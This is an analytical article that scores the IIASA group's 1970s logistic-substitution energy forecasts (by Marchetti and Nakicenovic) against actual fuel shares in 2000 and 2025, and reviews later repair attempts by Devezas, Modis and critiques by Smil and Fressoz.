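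The method also has no rule for telling a temporary disturbance from a new trend. Underground coal mining in the United States suddenly lost share to surface mining in the 1970s, possibly because of new safety rules. If the new trend had continued, underground mining would have disappeared by 1980. Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought this very unlikely and expected the old trend to return within a few years. But when gas in Britain departed from its fitted line in 1970, they treated the new direction as the true trend and dropped the earlier points. Both decisions were sensible, but they relied on knowledge of mines and pipelines, not on the algorithm. If a forecaster can decide case by case which deviations count, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the claim that trends always return.

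Oil prices rose sharply in 1973, and most of the data in the report end in 1974, so they cover only the start of the method's largest test. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected no lasting effect, since similar price changes in the past had not altered the rates of substitution. They suggested that the prices of other fuels would soon adjust, but called this only a hypothesis that needed more study.

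### Warnings and predictions

Marchetti and Nakicenovic called their projections exploratory and said their real work was to find order in the past. They named nuclear power as the weakest point in the forecast for the next fifty years. Marchetti had been even more cautious in 1975, when he wrote under one graph that it and the ones after it only illustrated the method and were not meant to have predictive value.

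But the 1979 report also says that the method's success with past data seems to give it great predictive power. In it, Marchetti and Nakicenovic listed their main disagreements with other forecasters. They expected that over the next fifty years coal would decline fairly quickly, natural gas would become very important, and solar, geothermal and fusion energy would play a negligible role.

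## How the world energy forecasts turned out

Most of the dates in the IIASA group's forecasts have passed. The fifty-year forecasts in the 1979 report run until about 2029, and annual statistics are available through 2025. The table scores the main forecasts.

| Forecast (year made) | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coal loses share fairly quickly (1979) | 33% of world energy in 1974, 25% in 2000, 28% in 2025 | Wrong |
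| Natural gas becomes dominant (1979) | 21% in 1974, 25% in 2000 and 2025 | Wrong |
| Nuclear power has 6% in 2000, or 10% in a faster variant (1979) | About 7% | 6% was close |
| Solar, geothermal and fusion energy stay negligible for fifty years (1979) | Solar at 2% or 4–5% in 2025, depending on the measure | Right for decades, now in doubt |
| Oil almost disappears from West Germany by 2000 (1979) | More than a third of Germany's energy in 2000 | Wrong |
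| A revival of coal is improbable (1975) | Record world coal use in 2025 | Wrong |

Some of the forecasts sound milder in words than on the graphs, and the curves are the better test because they give numbers. Marchetti and Nakicenovic predicted "a quite important role" for natural gas, which fits its actual share of a quarter of the world market. But their curve for gas passed half the market by 2000, and elsewhere they wrote of its "unexpected dominance".

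### The world in 2000

In *Energy scenarios*, Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008) compared Marchetti's forecast with the actual shares at the end of the century. They were sympathetic to the method and hoped to repair it, but called the result "an astonishing deviation". The table adds the shares for 1974, the last year in the group's world data, as a persistence forecast. Errors are in percentage points.

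| Fuel | Share in 1974 | Forecast for 2000 | Actual share in 2000 | Error of the forecast | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 44% | 25% | 37% | 12 | 7 |
| Gas | 21% | 52% | 25% | 27 | 4 |
| Coal | 33% | 10% | 25% | 15 | 8 |
| Average | | | | 18 | 6 |

A forecast that shares would stay at their 1974 levels would have had about a third of the logistic forecast's error. Small differences in the data do not change this. The 1974 shares leave out hydropower, which the figures for 2000 seem to include, but adding it to the 1974 total lowers the average error of the no-change forecast to about 5 points. The logistic forecast for oil also depends on the version of the graph. Extending the fitted lines in the group's 1978 tables gives 53% for gas and 10% for coal, close to the figures from Devezas and colleagues. With nuclear power at 6%, about 30% of the market remains for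 oil instead of 25%, which lowers the average error of the logistic forecast only from 18 points to 17.

The forecast correctly predicted that oil and coal would lose market share and that gas would gain some. But the shares of oil and coal fell only a little more than a third as far as predicted, and the share of gas rose about an eighth as far. According to Devezas and colleagues, the shares of most energy sources had been fairly flat since the mid-1980s.

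The logistic curves clearly beat persistence in the group's backtest for 1920 to 1970, but they did worse than persistence over part of the next half-century. The later result counts for more, because only that period was still in the future when Marchetti and Nakicenovic designed their rules.

### The world in 2025

Comparing the forecasts with recent data requires deciding how to count electricity. A coal-fired power station uses roughly three units of heat to make one unit of electricity. A solar panel makes electricity without burning fuel, so a statistician can count each unit of its electricity as one unit of energy or as the three units of fuel it replaces.

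The standard annual energy statistics come from the Energy Institute, a professional body in London. Their main measure is "total energy supply". Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* explains that this measure counts the energy in coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel before any of it becomes electricity, but counts solar, wind and hydropower only as the electricity they produce. In 2025 the world's solar panels and nuclear reactors each generated roughly 2,800 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours), yet nuclear power accounts for about 5% of total energy supply and solar for less than 2%. Carbon Brief argues that the measure inflates the share of fossil fuels.

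Marchetti and Nakicenovic converted nuclear electricity into the heat needed to make it, assuming power stations turn 33% of heat into electricity. For West Germany, they converted hydropower to its fuel equivalent in a similar way. A fair comparison with their forecasts should therefore convert solar and wind electricity to heat in the same way as nuclear electricity.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) put total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (EJ, billions of billions of joules), 1.7% more than the year before. *The 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy is now out*, a post by DB2 on an investment forum, reproduces the figures for the three main fuels as 201 EJ of oil, 166 EJ of coal and 151 EJ of gas. Solar, wind and hydropower together generated roughly 10,000 TWh. Dividing that output by 0.33 raises the world total to about 670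 EJ and lowers every fuel's share.

The group's papers do not list forecast shares for 2025, so the forecast column below comes from running its algorithm forward with the 1978 slopes. Nuclear power's share in 2000 is set at 6%, and that of SOLFUS, the hypothetical solar or fusion source, at 1%.

| Source | Share in 1974 | Forecast for 2025 | Actual, total energy supply | Actual, converted at 33% |
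|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 44% | 10% | 33% | 30% |
| Gas | 21% | 60% | 25% | 22% |
| Coal | 33% | 3% | 28% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 1% | 23% | 5% | 4–5% |
| Solar (SOLFUS in the forecast) | 0% | 4% | 2% | 4–5% |

Fifty years after the last data in the fit, the forecast's average error for the three fossil fuels has grown to about 27 points on either measure. The persistence forecast, which assumes no change from 1974, is off by only 7 or 8 points.

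The forecast for coal had the largest error in absolute terms. Its predicted 3% share would have been less than 20 EJ in 2025, but the actual figure was 166 EJ, more than twice as much as in 1974. The journalist Will Dalrymple reported from the launch of the 2026 statistics that coal, oil, gas, nuclear, hydro, wind and solar energy had all reached record highs.

### Nuclear power

The group's most accurate forecast was for nuclear power. Reactors worldwide generated about 2,450 TWh in 2000. At the report's conversion rate of 33%, that equals about 27 EJ of heat, or roughly 7% of the coal, oil, gas and nuclear energy the world used. The main forecast of 6% was about one percentage point too low, and the faster variant of 10% was about three points too high.

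This took some independence, because official expectations for nuclear power were too high. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1977 list of existing and planned plants implied at least 430 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1990, but the world had only about 350 gigawatts even in 2000. The US Atomic Energy Commission had been far more optimistic, as the energy scholar Smil (2006) recalled in *Energy at the Crossroads*. In 1974 it forecast that the United States alone would have 1,200 gigawatts by 2000, which was more than ten times the country's actual capacity in 2000.

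Marchetti and Nakicenovic made a similar cut for the United States, where official plans implied that nuclear power would supply 15% of the country's energy by 1990. They assumed 10% by 2000, and the actual share that year was about 8%. Their scenario for Canada, which they called prudent, was about 16% in 2000, roughly twice the actual figure. In France, the official plans implied 14% in 1981, which was about right.

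But the forecast had nuclear power's share growing at a steady logistic rate, from 6% in 2000 to more than 20% in the 2020s. The actual share stopped growing, which Carbon Brief dates to the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and later shrank. The forecast for 2000 was close because the slow curve happened to meet a share that had already levelled off. The 6% figure also came from the group's judgment about construction delays rather than from a fitted line.

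### Solar power

In 1975 Marchetti wrote that the slow pace of substitution "rules out" a sizable share for solar or fusion energy before 2050. He concluded that the world had to "go nuclear or bust". The 1979 report gave new sources a negligible role for the next fifty years.

For most of that time this was a better forecast than those of solar power's supporters. Smil cites Bent Sørensen, who in 1980 expected renewables to supply 49% of American energy by 2005, including 11% from solar panels and 5% from wind. The actual shares were 0.08% from solar panels and 0.04% from wind. Fusion still supplies no energy, and geothermal supplies less than 1% of the world's total.

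Solar panels accounted for more than a quarter of the growth in world energy supply in 2025, more than any other source, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. This was the first time a modern renewable source had led the growth.

Solar power's speed is a direct test of the group's time constant for the world, about 100 years, or a log-odds slope of 0.046 a year. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives growth of 30% for solar energy in 2025 and 1.7% for energy supply as a whole. Everything except solar grew by about 1.3%, so the log-odds of solar's share rose by

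ln(1.30) − ln(1.013) ≈ 0.25

That is more than five times the slope the group considered typical. If it lasted, solar would take about 18 years to go from 1% to half the market. Converting solar electricity to its fuel equivalent instead of counting it directly hardly changes this result, because multiplying every year's output by three leaves the growth rate unchanged.

Solar has grown at roughly this speed for much longer than a single year. World solar electricity generation rose from about 1 TWh in 2000 to roughly 2,800 TWh in 2025, an average slope of about 0.3.

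Marchetti and Nakicenovic would have expected solar's growth to slow at 2% or 3% of the market. Whether solar has passed that point depends on the accounting, since its share is just under 2% of total energy supply but between 4% and 5% after conversion. Nuclear power is a reason to take their warning seriously, because its slope was about 0.2 in the early 1970s and its growth stalled soon afterwards. Solar has grown faster than nuclear did, and for much longer, but it could still slow down.

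The forecast for 2050 could still prove wrong even if solar's growth slowed sharply. If its slope fell at once to 0.046, the old world average, its converted share would still rise from about 4.5% to 13% by 2050, nearly three times nuclear power's share today. If the present slope holds until the 1979 deadline of 2029, solar will have 11% after conversion, or between 4% and 5% of total energy supply. Someone might still call its role small on the second measure.

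In the table for 2025, SOLFUS's forecast share of 4% is close to solar's converted share, but only because two errors cancelled out. SOLFUS was forecast to have 1% of the market in 2000, when solar had almost none, and then to grow far more slowly than solar did.

### Forecasts for individual countries

The 1979 report forecast that oil would fall to 10% of the energy used by the European members of the OECD, a group of industrialized countries, by 2000, and that natural gas would become their main source. Oil's actual share that year was nearly 40%, well above that of gas.

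Marchetti and Nakicenovic forecast that oil would disappear from use in Belgium and the Netherlands as early as 1990. They found the Belgian result "a bit hard to swallow on technical grounds" and asked how cars would run in 1995. They considered whether their line for gas was too steep, but calculated that slower growth of gas would delay the end of oil by only a few years. They concluded that, if the method could be trusted, something drastic would happen to the car within twenty years, probably in Belgium, the Netherlands or West Germany. Cars in all three countries still ran almost entirely on gasoline and diesel in 2000.

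Japan's energy use did not follow the forecast curves either. The curves showed oil, gas and nuclear power with equal shares at the turn of the century, but oil still supplied about half of the country's energy.

The forecast for Britain was partly right. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected gas to dominate there for several decades, and by 2000 it had become the country's largest energy source. But oil, which they had expected to nearly vanish by then, was close behind. In the United States, gas gained little before 2000 and then rose to more than a third of energy use, almost level with oil. Coal has since lost most of its market in both countries. Some of the predicted changes happened in rich countries, but decades late, and growth in coal use elsewhere, above all in China, outweighed them in the world total.

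The lines for Belgium and the Netherlands rested on only about fifteen years of data, from a period when gas was spreading rapidly from the huge Groningen field. The lines fit those years well but did not help predict what came next, though Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that the good fit gave weight to their conclusions about Belgium.

### Total energy use and other forecasts of the period

At Marchetti's growth rate of 2% a year, world energy use would rise from about 197 EJ in 1970, according to the group's data, to about 590 EJ in 2025. The actual total energy supply was within 3% of that. If solar, wind and hydropower are counted as the fuel needed to generate the same electricity, his figure is about 13% too low, which is still very good after 55 years. Ordinary exponential extrapolation worked well for total energy use, even though the logistic curves failed to predict the shares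 of individual energy sources.

Marchetti's related forecast about oil reserves also holds up. A year after the oil shock, he argued that the world would never exhaust its oil, because the market would switch to other sources first. The world has not run short of oil, but it still depends on it.

The same kind of extrapolation failed for the United States. Marchetti described 3% annual growth in energy use as the American trend. At that rate, consumption would have risen from about 72 EJ in 1970 to about 175 EJ in 2000, but the country used just over 100 EJ that year. He hedged by plotting the American forecast for two growth rates.

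Most other forecasters made this mistake. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, looked back at long-range forecasts of American energy use. The actual figure for 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of projections they took from a government review. The table compares four of the forecasts they examined with the trend Marchetti described, using their figure of 103 EJ for actual energy use.

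| Forecast | Year made | Energy use in 2000 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute (middle projection) | 1963 | 141 EJ | 37% |
| US government (Dupree and West) | 1972 | 201 EJ | 95% |
| Dupree's revision after the oil embargo | 1975 | 172 EJ | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, economists | 1979 | 168 EJ | 63% |
| Marchetti's 3% trend | 1975 | 175 EJ | 70% |

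Hudson and Jorgenson used an econometric model, which estimates from past data how energy use responds to prices and income. Their assumptions about oil and electricity prices in 2000 were about right, but their forecast of energy use was more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues also cite a study of American utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, in which econometric methods did no better than simple extrapolation and judgment. Marchetti's low opinion of complicated models over long periods therefore had some basis. But his own method's forecast of gas's share in 2000 was more than twice the actual share, a larger relative error than any in the table.

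Those American forecasts concern total energy, which is a different problem from forecasting shares, but Craig and colleagues also examined one forecast of a share. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, extrapolated the exponential growth in the share of energy used to generate electricity. His curve reached 50% in 2000, when the actual figure was 33%. That error of 17 percentage points is almost the same as the average error of the logistic forecast for the world. Unlike Starr's curve, a logistic curve cannot exceed 100%, but this limit did not make the forecast any better because no fuel's share came near it.

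Amory Lovins, a physicist who campaigned for renewable energy, was the main exception among the forecasters of total energy use. His 1976 "soft path" scenario, designed to show that a low-energy future was possible, came very close to the actual American total for 2000. Like Marchetti's forecast for the world, though, it combined a nearly correct total with the wrong mix of energy sources. Smil points out that Lovins expected about 32 EJ from renewable sources, while the country got 3.2 EJ from new renewables.

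A forecast can also be right for a single year by luck. Craig and colleagues show that the 1963 forecast by Resources for the Future was almost exactly right for 1980 because energy use grew faster than predicted in the 1960s and more slowly after the oil embargo. By 2000 the forecast was far too high. Nuclear power's 6% share has a similar weakness as evidence for the logistic method.

Craig and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a long-range energy model the way engineers validate a satellite orbit calculation. That would require the system's structure to stay constant over time and under conditions the model leaves out. Marchetti and Nakicenovic claimed to have found this kind of constancy in market shares that returned to their old trends after every war and price shock, but the shares did not return to those trends after 1974.

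### IIASA's scenario models

IIASA produced a second set of long-range energy projections, and criticisms of those do not apply to the logistic curves. IIASA (1975), a status report on the energy project, has separate chapters on Marchetti's work and on a linear programming model by Leo Schrattenholzer. Linear programming finds the best solution within fixed limits, which in energy planning usually means the cheapest mix of fuels and power stations that meets a given demand. The main energy study used computer models of this kind to build its scenarios.

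Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at IIASA, examined those scenarios in the early 1980s. According to Craig and colleagues, he took some of the study's main input assumptions and almost exactly reproduced its results with a hand calculator, so the large and expensive models had added very little. He concluded that the projections of energy supply were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis". In a 1984 critique in *Nature*, Keepin and Brian Wynne also showed that small changes in the assumptions could greatly alter the supply scenarios.

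The logistic forecasts for coal, oil and gas depended mainly on past market shares. The forecast for coal's share stayed the same whatever the group assumed about nuclear power, and it was 15 percentage points too low in 2000.

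## Explanations for the energy failure and attempts to repair the model

Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought that wars, price shocks and governments could push fuels off their trend lines only temporarily. Vaclav Smil rejected this in a 2000 article. Devezas and colleagues quote his view that after 1973 "many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale", and that steady substitution gave way to largely stable shares. The causes he suggested included a worldwide revival of coal, a shrinking nuclear industry, the end of Japan's boom, the collapse of the Soviet Union and unexpectedly large gains in efficiency in China.

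### Did the shocks fade?

One of the shocks reversed, which allows a test of the IIASA group's claim. Marchetti (1984), in *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets and the Chances for Natural Gas*, predicted that oil prices would soon fall because earlier price spikes had lasted about ten years. The price roughly halved in 1986. If high prices alone had kept the fuels' market shares off their lines, the shares should then have started to return to them.

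The shares did not return to their lines. In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's main example, the recovery from the Depression years took about twenty years. At that pace, even counting from the price fall, the shares should have been back on their lines by about 2006. But Smil pointed out in *The Pace of Energy Transitions* (2010) that natural gas supplied 24% of the world's energy in 2008, half of what forecasters had predicted in the early 1980s. Coal supplied 29%, slightly more than in 1973 by his figures, and the world was burning twice as much of it. The IIASA data put coal's share in the early 1970s higher, at about a third, but neither set of figures shows the rapid decline that the group predicted.

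IIASA was slow to acknowledge the problem. In 2002 Nakicenovic still described the competition between energy sources as a regular process that followed fairly simple rules. Devezas and colleagues noticed that the data in his graph stopped in the early 1990s.

Some of Smil's causes explain the failure better than others. Nuclear power took 27 years from the opening of the first commercial plant in 1956 to reach 10% of world electricity, and then its growth largely stopped. But its share of total energy in 2000 was close to the IIASA forecast, and the forecasts for gas and coal had already failed by then, so the nuclear stall matters mainly for the forecasts for 2025.

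Policy probably did more to hold back gas. The European Community restricted its use in power stations in 1975, and the United States did the same for new power stations in 1978, because both feared shortages. The American rules lasted until 1987 and the European ones until 1991.

Gas is also expensive to move over long distances, as Marchetti knew. He calculated that doubling the diameter of the largest pipelines to 3 meters would double their economic range to about 6,000 kilometers. He took the rise of gas as given and expected engineers to remove the obstacle, calling the curves "a challenge to the ingenuity of scientists and engineers". But the largest long-distance gas pipelines are still no more than about 1.5 meters in diameter.

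The coal forecast failed mainly because energy use grew in countries that relied heavily on coal. A line fitted to world shares contains no information about where energy use will grow. Suppose coal supplies 30% of the energy in rich countries and 70% in a poorer country that uses a tenth of the world's energy. Coal's world share is then 34%. Later, the rich countries have cut coal to 20%, but the poorer country, still at 70%, uses a quarter of the world's energy. Coal's world share is now 32.5%, barely lower than before, although no country has become more dependent on coal. China, which got about 70% of its energy from coal in 2008, had this effect on the real figures.

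The timing is a problem for any explanation that begins with the oil shock. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, noted that coal and gas began to deviate from their fitted lines as early as the mid-1960s. By 1974, before the shock had had much time to take effect, gas was already three percentage points below the IIASA group's line. The shock may therefore have reinforced a change that had already begun.

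### Smil's own expectations

Smil also argued that energy systems change slowly because nobody quickly writes off such large investments. The oil industry alone has about 3,000 large tankers and more than 300,000 miles of pipelines. In *The Pace of Energy Transitions*, he argued that the larger the existing system, the longer it takes to replace. When fossil fuels overtook wood and other plant fuels in the 1890s, each supplied the equivalent of about half a billion tons of oil a year. Replacing just half of the world's fossil fuels in 2008 would have taken the equivalent of 4.5 billion tons.

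This argument explains slowness, but it does not fit solar power well, which has gained share far faster than oil or gas did, in a much larger market. In 2006 Smil wrote that "there is no Moore's law for energy systems", meaning that they would not improve at the regular, rapid pace of computer chips. In 2010 he mocked the idea that the price of solar cells could halve every eighteen months, because that would bring it to 1% of its starting level in a decade. Solar modules then cost nearly $5 a watt at retail, and manufacturers now sell them for roughly 10 cents. Retail and factory prices are not strictly comparable, and the fall took about fifteen years, but Smil was wrong to dismiss a fall on that scale. He was right that the old trends had broken, but his reasons did not help him predict which new source would grow quickly.

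### Efficiency as a competing source

Devezas and colleagues accepted that the forecasts had failed but thought logistic substitution was still going on. In their view, Marchetti had chosen the wrong competitors.

One attempt to repair the model began by combining oil and gas into one source. The two fuels come from similar rocks, the same companies often supply both, and the ratio between them had been fairly constant. Combining them also made the history look more regular, with each source dominant for about a century.

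Merging oil and gas removes the IIASA group's largest error, because a shift from oil to gas no longer counts as substitution. But the combined forecast is still too high. The group's figures give the two fuels a total share of 77% in 2000, up from 65% in 1974. Their actual share in 2000 was 62%.

The more original step was to count efficiency as an energy source. If better windows halve a house's heating bill, they do the same job as extra fuel. To measure this for the whole world, Devezas and colleagues used economic output per unit of energy, which rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000. Suppose that this ratio has grown by a factor r since the starting year, and that a fossil fuel has a share s of the energy actually used. Then

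adjusted share of the fuel = s/r

share credited to efficiency = s − s/r

In their example, a fossil fuel has 45% of the market and output per unit of energy has grown 1.5-fold. The fuel's adjusted share is 45%/1.5 = 30%, and they assign the remaining 15% to efficiency. They made this correction only for fossil fuels.

For 2000, an r of 1.45 lowers oil's share from 37% to 26% and the shares of coal and gas from 25% to 17% each. Efficiency has a share of 27%, slightly more than any fuel. This brings oil almost exactly to Marchetti's forecast but moves gas even further below his forecast of 52%.

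The correction itself produces much of the substitution that appears in the adjusted data. If a fuel's actual share never changes while output per unit of energy grows by 2% a year, its adjusted share falls by 2% a year. On a log-odds graph, this decline is nearly a straight line, with a slope of about −0.027 when the adjusted share is 25% and −0.023 when it is 12%. Even if fuel shares were completely stable, a graph of the adjusted shares would therefore show every fuel in what looks like a logistic decline.

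Devezas and colleagues also fitted their curves partly to another forecast, the US Energy Information Administration's projections for the years up to 2020. These had fuel shares staying almost constant and output per unit of energy growing by about 2% a year. Devezas and colleagues acknowledged that a country can raise its output per unit of energy by moving from manufacturing to services, without becoming more technically efficient, but argued that such moves should balance out worldwide. They do balance out when a factory moves abroad, but not when people everywhere spend a growing share of their income on services.

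### What the efficiency model predicted

The paper's main forecast is that the logistic pattern would continue if a new source, such as a mix of renewables and nuclear power, reached 30% of the market around 2050. Because this forecast only gives a condition for the model to hold, it cannot fail in the way that Marchetti's forecast for gas did.

In a second method, which gave dates, Devezas and colleagues divided world energy into coal, oil with gas, and everything else. They fitted an equation that gives the year for any mix of the three, then searched for mixes that gave later and later years. Renewables and nuclear power reach 30% of the mix in 2034 and 60% in 2100 without the efficiency correction, or in 2014 and 2040 with it.

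The first of these dates has passed, but it hardly tests the model. In the 2010s non-fossil sources, including firewood, supplied about 19% of the world's energy. If output per unit of energy rose by 45% up to 2000 and by 2% a year afterwards, r was about 1.9 in 2014. Dividing the 81% for fossil fuels by 1.9 leaves about 42%, and rescaling the three shares to add up to 100% again raises the non-fossil share from 19% to 31%. The model could therefore reach its 2014 figure without any change in the fuels people used. The same arithmetic gives 38% for 2030, compared with a forecast of 40%.

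The uncorrected forecast of 30% in 2034 is a better test because it requires fossil fuels to lose a large part of the market.

### Modis's two refits

Theodore Modis, a forecasting consultant who also used logistic curves to argue against runaway technological progress, conceded that Marchetti's picture was "unquestionably no longer valid" and fitted new lines to data from 1965 onwards.

He did this twice, and the dates are easy to confuse because he posted both papers online in the autumn of 2024. The first appeared in a journal in 2019 and uses statistics published up to May 2018. The second, *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024), is a chapter in a book that Devezas co-edited. It uses statistics up to July 2021 and describes the 2019 article as three years old, so the chapter dates from about 2022.

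The table compares their forecasts for 2050, with the figures from the 2019 article converted from tons of oil to exajoules (EJ).

| Source | 2019 article | Chapter of about 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 27% (192 EJ) | 15% (114 EJ) |
| Oil | 29% (201 EJ) | 15% (119 EJ) |
| Gas and hydropower | 38% (267 EJ) | 38% (291 EJ) |
| Nuclear | 1% (7 EJ) | 4% (31 EJ) |
| Renewables other than hydropower | 5% (38 EJ) | 28% (216 EJ) |

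In the 2019 article, renewables grow entirely at the expense of nuclear power and barely affect coal and oil. In the chapter, nuclear power keeps its share and renewables replace nearly half of the market for coal and oil. Three more years of data and a new grouping of the fuels raised the projected 2050 share of renewables fivefold.

Modis said the results differed because BP, the energy company whose statistics he used, had restated its data in exajoules. But a change of units cannot alter market shares. The two papers start from very different levels, with renewables at 1.1% in 2018 in the article and 7% in 2022 in the chapter. Growing that much in four years would require a log-odds slope of almost 0.5 a year, much steeper than even solar power's. BP's 2018 review put the renewables share at about 3.6% in 2017, so the 2019 article started far too low. It also had renewables growing slowly,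 with a slope of about 0.05, close to the old IIASA figure for the world.

The papers also group the fuels differently. Both papers combine coal with oil because the two fuels are heavy polluters. The 2019 article also pairs gas with hydropower, but the chapter separates them again. Devezas and colleagues had paired oil with gas, for reasons that Modis dismissed as secondary. Modis wrote that he was looking for combinations that would produce straight lines. There are 203 ways to group six energy sources, so it is not surprising that some give straight lines over fifty years. A grouping's fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the future.

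### Checking Modis's forecasts for 2025

Both refits gave definite numbers for 2025, unlike the efficiency model. The table's "converted" figures use BP's assumption that power stations turn about 40% of heat into electricity, instead of the IIASA group's 33%.

| | 2019 article | Chapter of about 2022 | Actual 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 607 EJ | 620 EJ | Just over 600 EJ, or about 655 EJ converted |
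| Coal | 176 EJ | 157 EJ | 166 EJ |
| Oil | 196 EJ | 175 EJ | 201 EJ |
| Gas | 147 EJ | 160 EJ | 151 EJ |
| Renewables other than hydropower | 10 EJ | 59 EJ | Wind and solar alone: about 20 EJ, or 50 EJ converted |

The older forecast did better for oil and gas, mainly because it predicted little change. The combined share of coal and oil fell only from 63% in 2018 to 61% in 2025, so this was close to a persistence forecast. It badly underestimated renewables. Solar panels alone generated about 10 EJ of electricity in 2025, as much as the forecast allowed for all renewables other than hydropower.

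The chapter did much better on renewables. It was written when wind power was still well ahead of solar, and it forecast that solar would overtake wind around 2024. The two were about level in 2025. It also forecast 26 EJ of solar energy, which is close to the actual figure after conversion. This was a success, although the forecast looked only about four years ahead and overestimated the decline of oil.

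Modis also forecast American oil production in the 2019 article, and this forecast failed. He fitted one logistic curve to conventional oil and another to oil from fracking, and called both fits excellent. He put the peak of fracking in February 2021, plus or minus a year and a half at 95% confidence. He expected total American output to fall from 4,257 million barrels in 2018 to 2,900 million in 2025. The country produced roughly 4,900 million barrels in 2025, nearly 70% more than he forecast.

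The forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but they cannot all be right. Three logistic forecasts give nuclear power 1%, 4% and about 30% of world energy in that year. The highest figure comes from a model by Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), which also gave coal about 5%, according to International Futures' *Energy Forecasts*. The 2019 article has nuclear output falling by almost three-quarters from its 2018 level, while even the most pessimistic scenario in Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026*, which compares scenarios from several organizations, has nuclear energy growing by 31%.

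Modis wrote in the chapter that the uncertainty of the share forecasts could not be reliably quantified, but also that the continuation of established processes "will ensure that the forecasts made in this paper come true". He did not expect even breakthroughs in artificial intelligence to change most of the curves, because the data already included the technology's early years. The same argument could have been made about fracking in 2018, when the data already included ten years of its rapid growth.

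### Do energy sources replace each other at all?

Devezas and Modis argued about how to group the competing energy sources, while the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz doubts that energy sources mainly compete. In *The myth of energy transition* (CNRS News, 2025), he argues that over the past two centuries people have added new sources to old ones and used more of almost all of them.

Fressoz's best example is wood. On a graph of market shares it declines towards zero, but he says the world's annual output of firewood has risen from one billion cubic meters in 1960 to two billion. In *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil*, he adds that wood supplied twice as much energy as nuclear power in 2024.

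The IIASA method badly underestimated the use of wood and coal. In 1984 Marchetti used his forecast shares to estimate how much of each fuel the world would burn from 1975 to 2050. He estimated that wood use would equal 2.5 billion tons of coal over the whole period, but at the present rate the world burns that much firewood in about five years. His figure for coal was 80 billion tons, but by 2025 the world had already burned roughly 200 billion.

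World coal use is now about 8.8 billion tons a year, and China alone burns as much as the whole world did in 1980. But one figure from Fressoz's book looks wrong. *The Accumulation of Energies*, Bickhardt's (2025) review of the book, quotes a 300% increase in coal between 1980 and 2010, while standard statistics show an increase of about 100%.

Fressoz also argues that energy sources depend on each other. Coal mines needed wooden props to hold up their tunnels. In the early twentieth century, British mines used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic meters of props a year, about as much wood as the British had burned as fuel a century earlier. Oil increased the demand for coal, because cars need steel, and roads and bridges need steel and cement. In 2020, steelmakers still burned about a billion tons of coal to make three-quarters of the world's steel.

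Market shares cannot reveal such links. They always add up to 100%, so one source's gain appears as another's loss whether the two compete or support each other. Suppose a country uses 80 units of coal and 20 of oil, and later uses 120 of coal and 180 of oil, with half of the extra coal going into steel for cars. Coal's share has fallen from 80% to 40%, as if oil had replaced it, but coal use has risen, partly because oil use grew.

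Bickhardt credits Marchetti with popularizing this way of drawing energy history. Earlier graphs stacked the amounts of each energy source, so readers could see the total growing. The historian Unger (2013) had already made Fressoz's objection in *Energy Transitions in History*, writing that older forms of energy persisted alongside new ones. Gross and Needham agree that new energies almost never replace old ones completely.

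### Replacement within countries and uses

Critics reply that world totals hide real replacements. The Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* points out that the world has about eight times as many people as at the start of the industrial revolution, so rising totals are no surprise. Wood and other plant fuels supplied just over half of the world's energy in 1900. Used in traditional ways, they now supply about 5%, mostly in poor countries, and many rich countries have almost entirely given up those uses.

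Replacement can also be quick. France moved its electricity from fossil fuels to nuclear power in about twenty years, according to *The energy transition* in the Encyclopédie de l'énergie. Smil's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, in Scientific American, reports that US coal use fell by 20% between 2001 and 2012, while power companies were switching to gas. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. In these cases the amount of the old fuel fell, as well as its share.

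Fressoz accepts some of this. He told CNRS News that diesel engines did replace steam engines, that whale oil disappeared as an energy source, and that one can speak of a real transition in electricity. But he added that electricity accounts for only 40% of carbon dioxide emissions.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as a market. A railroad needs one locomotive to pull a train, so each diesel it buys can replace a steam engine. Fisher and Pry's model describes this kind of replacement. "World energy" combines cooking, steelmaking, driving and hundreds of other uses, so a fuel can lose one use and grow in another, as coal did in losing the railroads and gaining power stations.

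Even within one use, an older energy source sometimes replaces a newer one. Marchetti wrote in 1984 that he had never found a revival in any substitution he had analyzed. The Drax power station in northern England, once the country's largest coal plant, has since switched to wood. Fressoz estimates that it burns at least four times as much wood as all of Britain did two centuries ago.

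## Forecasts for transport networks and long economic waves

Around 1980 the IIASA group moved on from the market shares of fuels and began to fit logistic curves to absolute amounts, such as miles of railroad and numbers of cars.

Marchetti (1980) justified the step in *Society as a Learning System*, where he argued that learning is a random search and that random searches follow logistic curves. His examples included a child's vocabulary, which grew along such a curve towards about 2,500 words, and chemists' discovery of about fifty stable elements between roughly 1750 and 1850. He found the same shape in the efficiency of steam engines and lamps, and concluded that society as a whole learns this way too.

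In these examples Marchetti knew the ceiling, because an engine cannot be more than 100% efficient and he counted only the elements that chemists could find with the methods of the period. But nobody knows in advance how many cars a country will have. The table lists the group's main applications outside energy.

| What the group fitted | Ceiling | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American road vehicles that were cars and not horses | Known (100%) | None, because the replacement was over |
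| Length of canals, railroads, roads and gas pipelines | Estimated, or taken from finished networks | Road and pipeline building would soon tail off |
| Number of cars | Estimated | Most rich countries already had nearly all the cars they would ever have |
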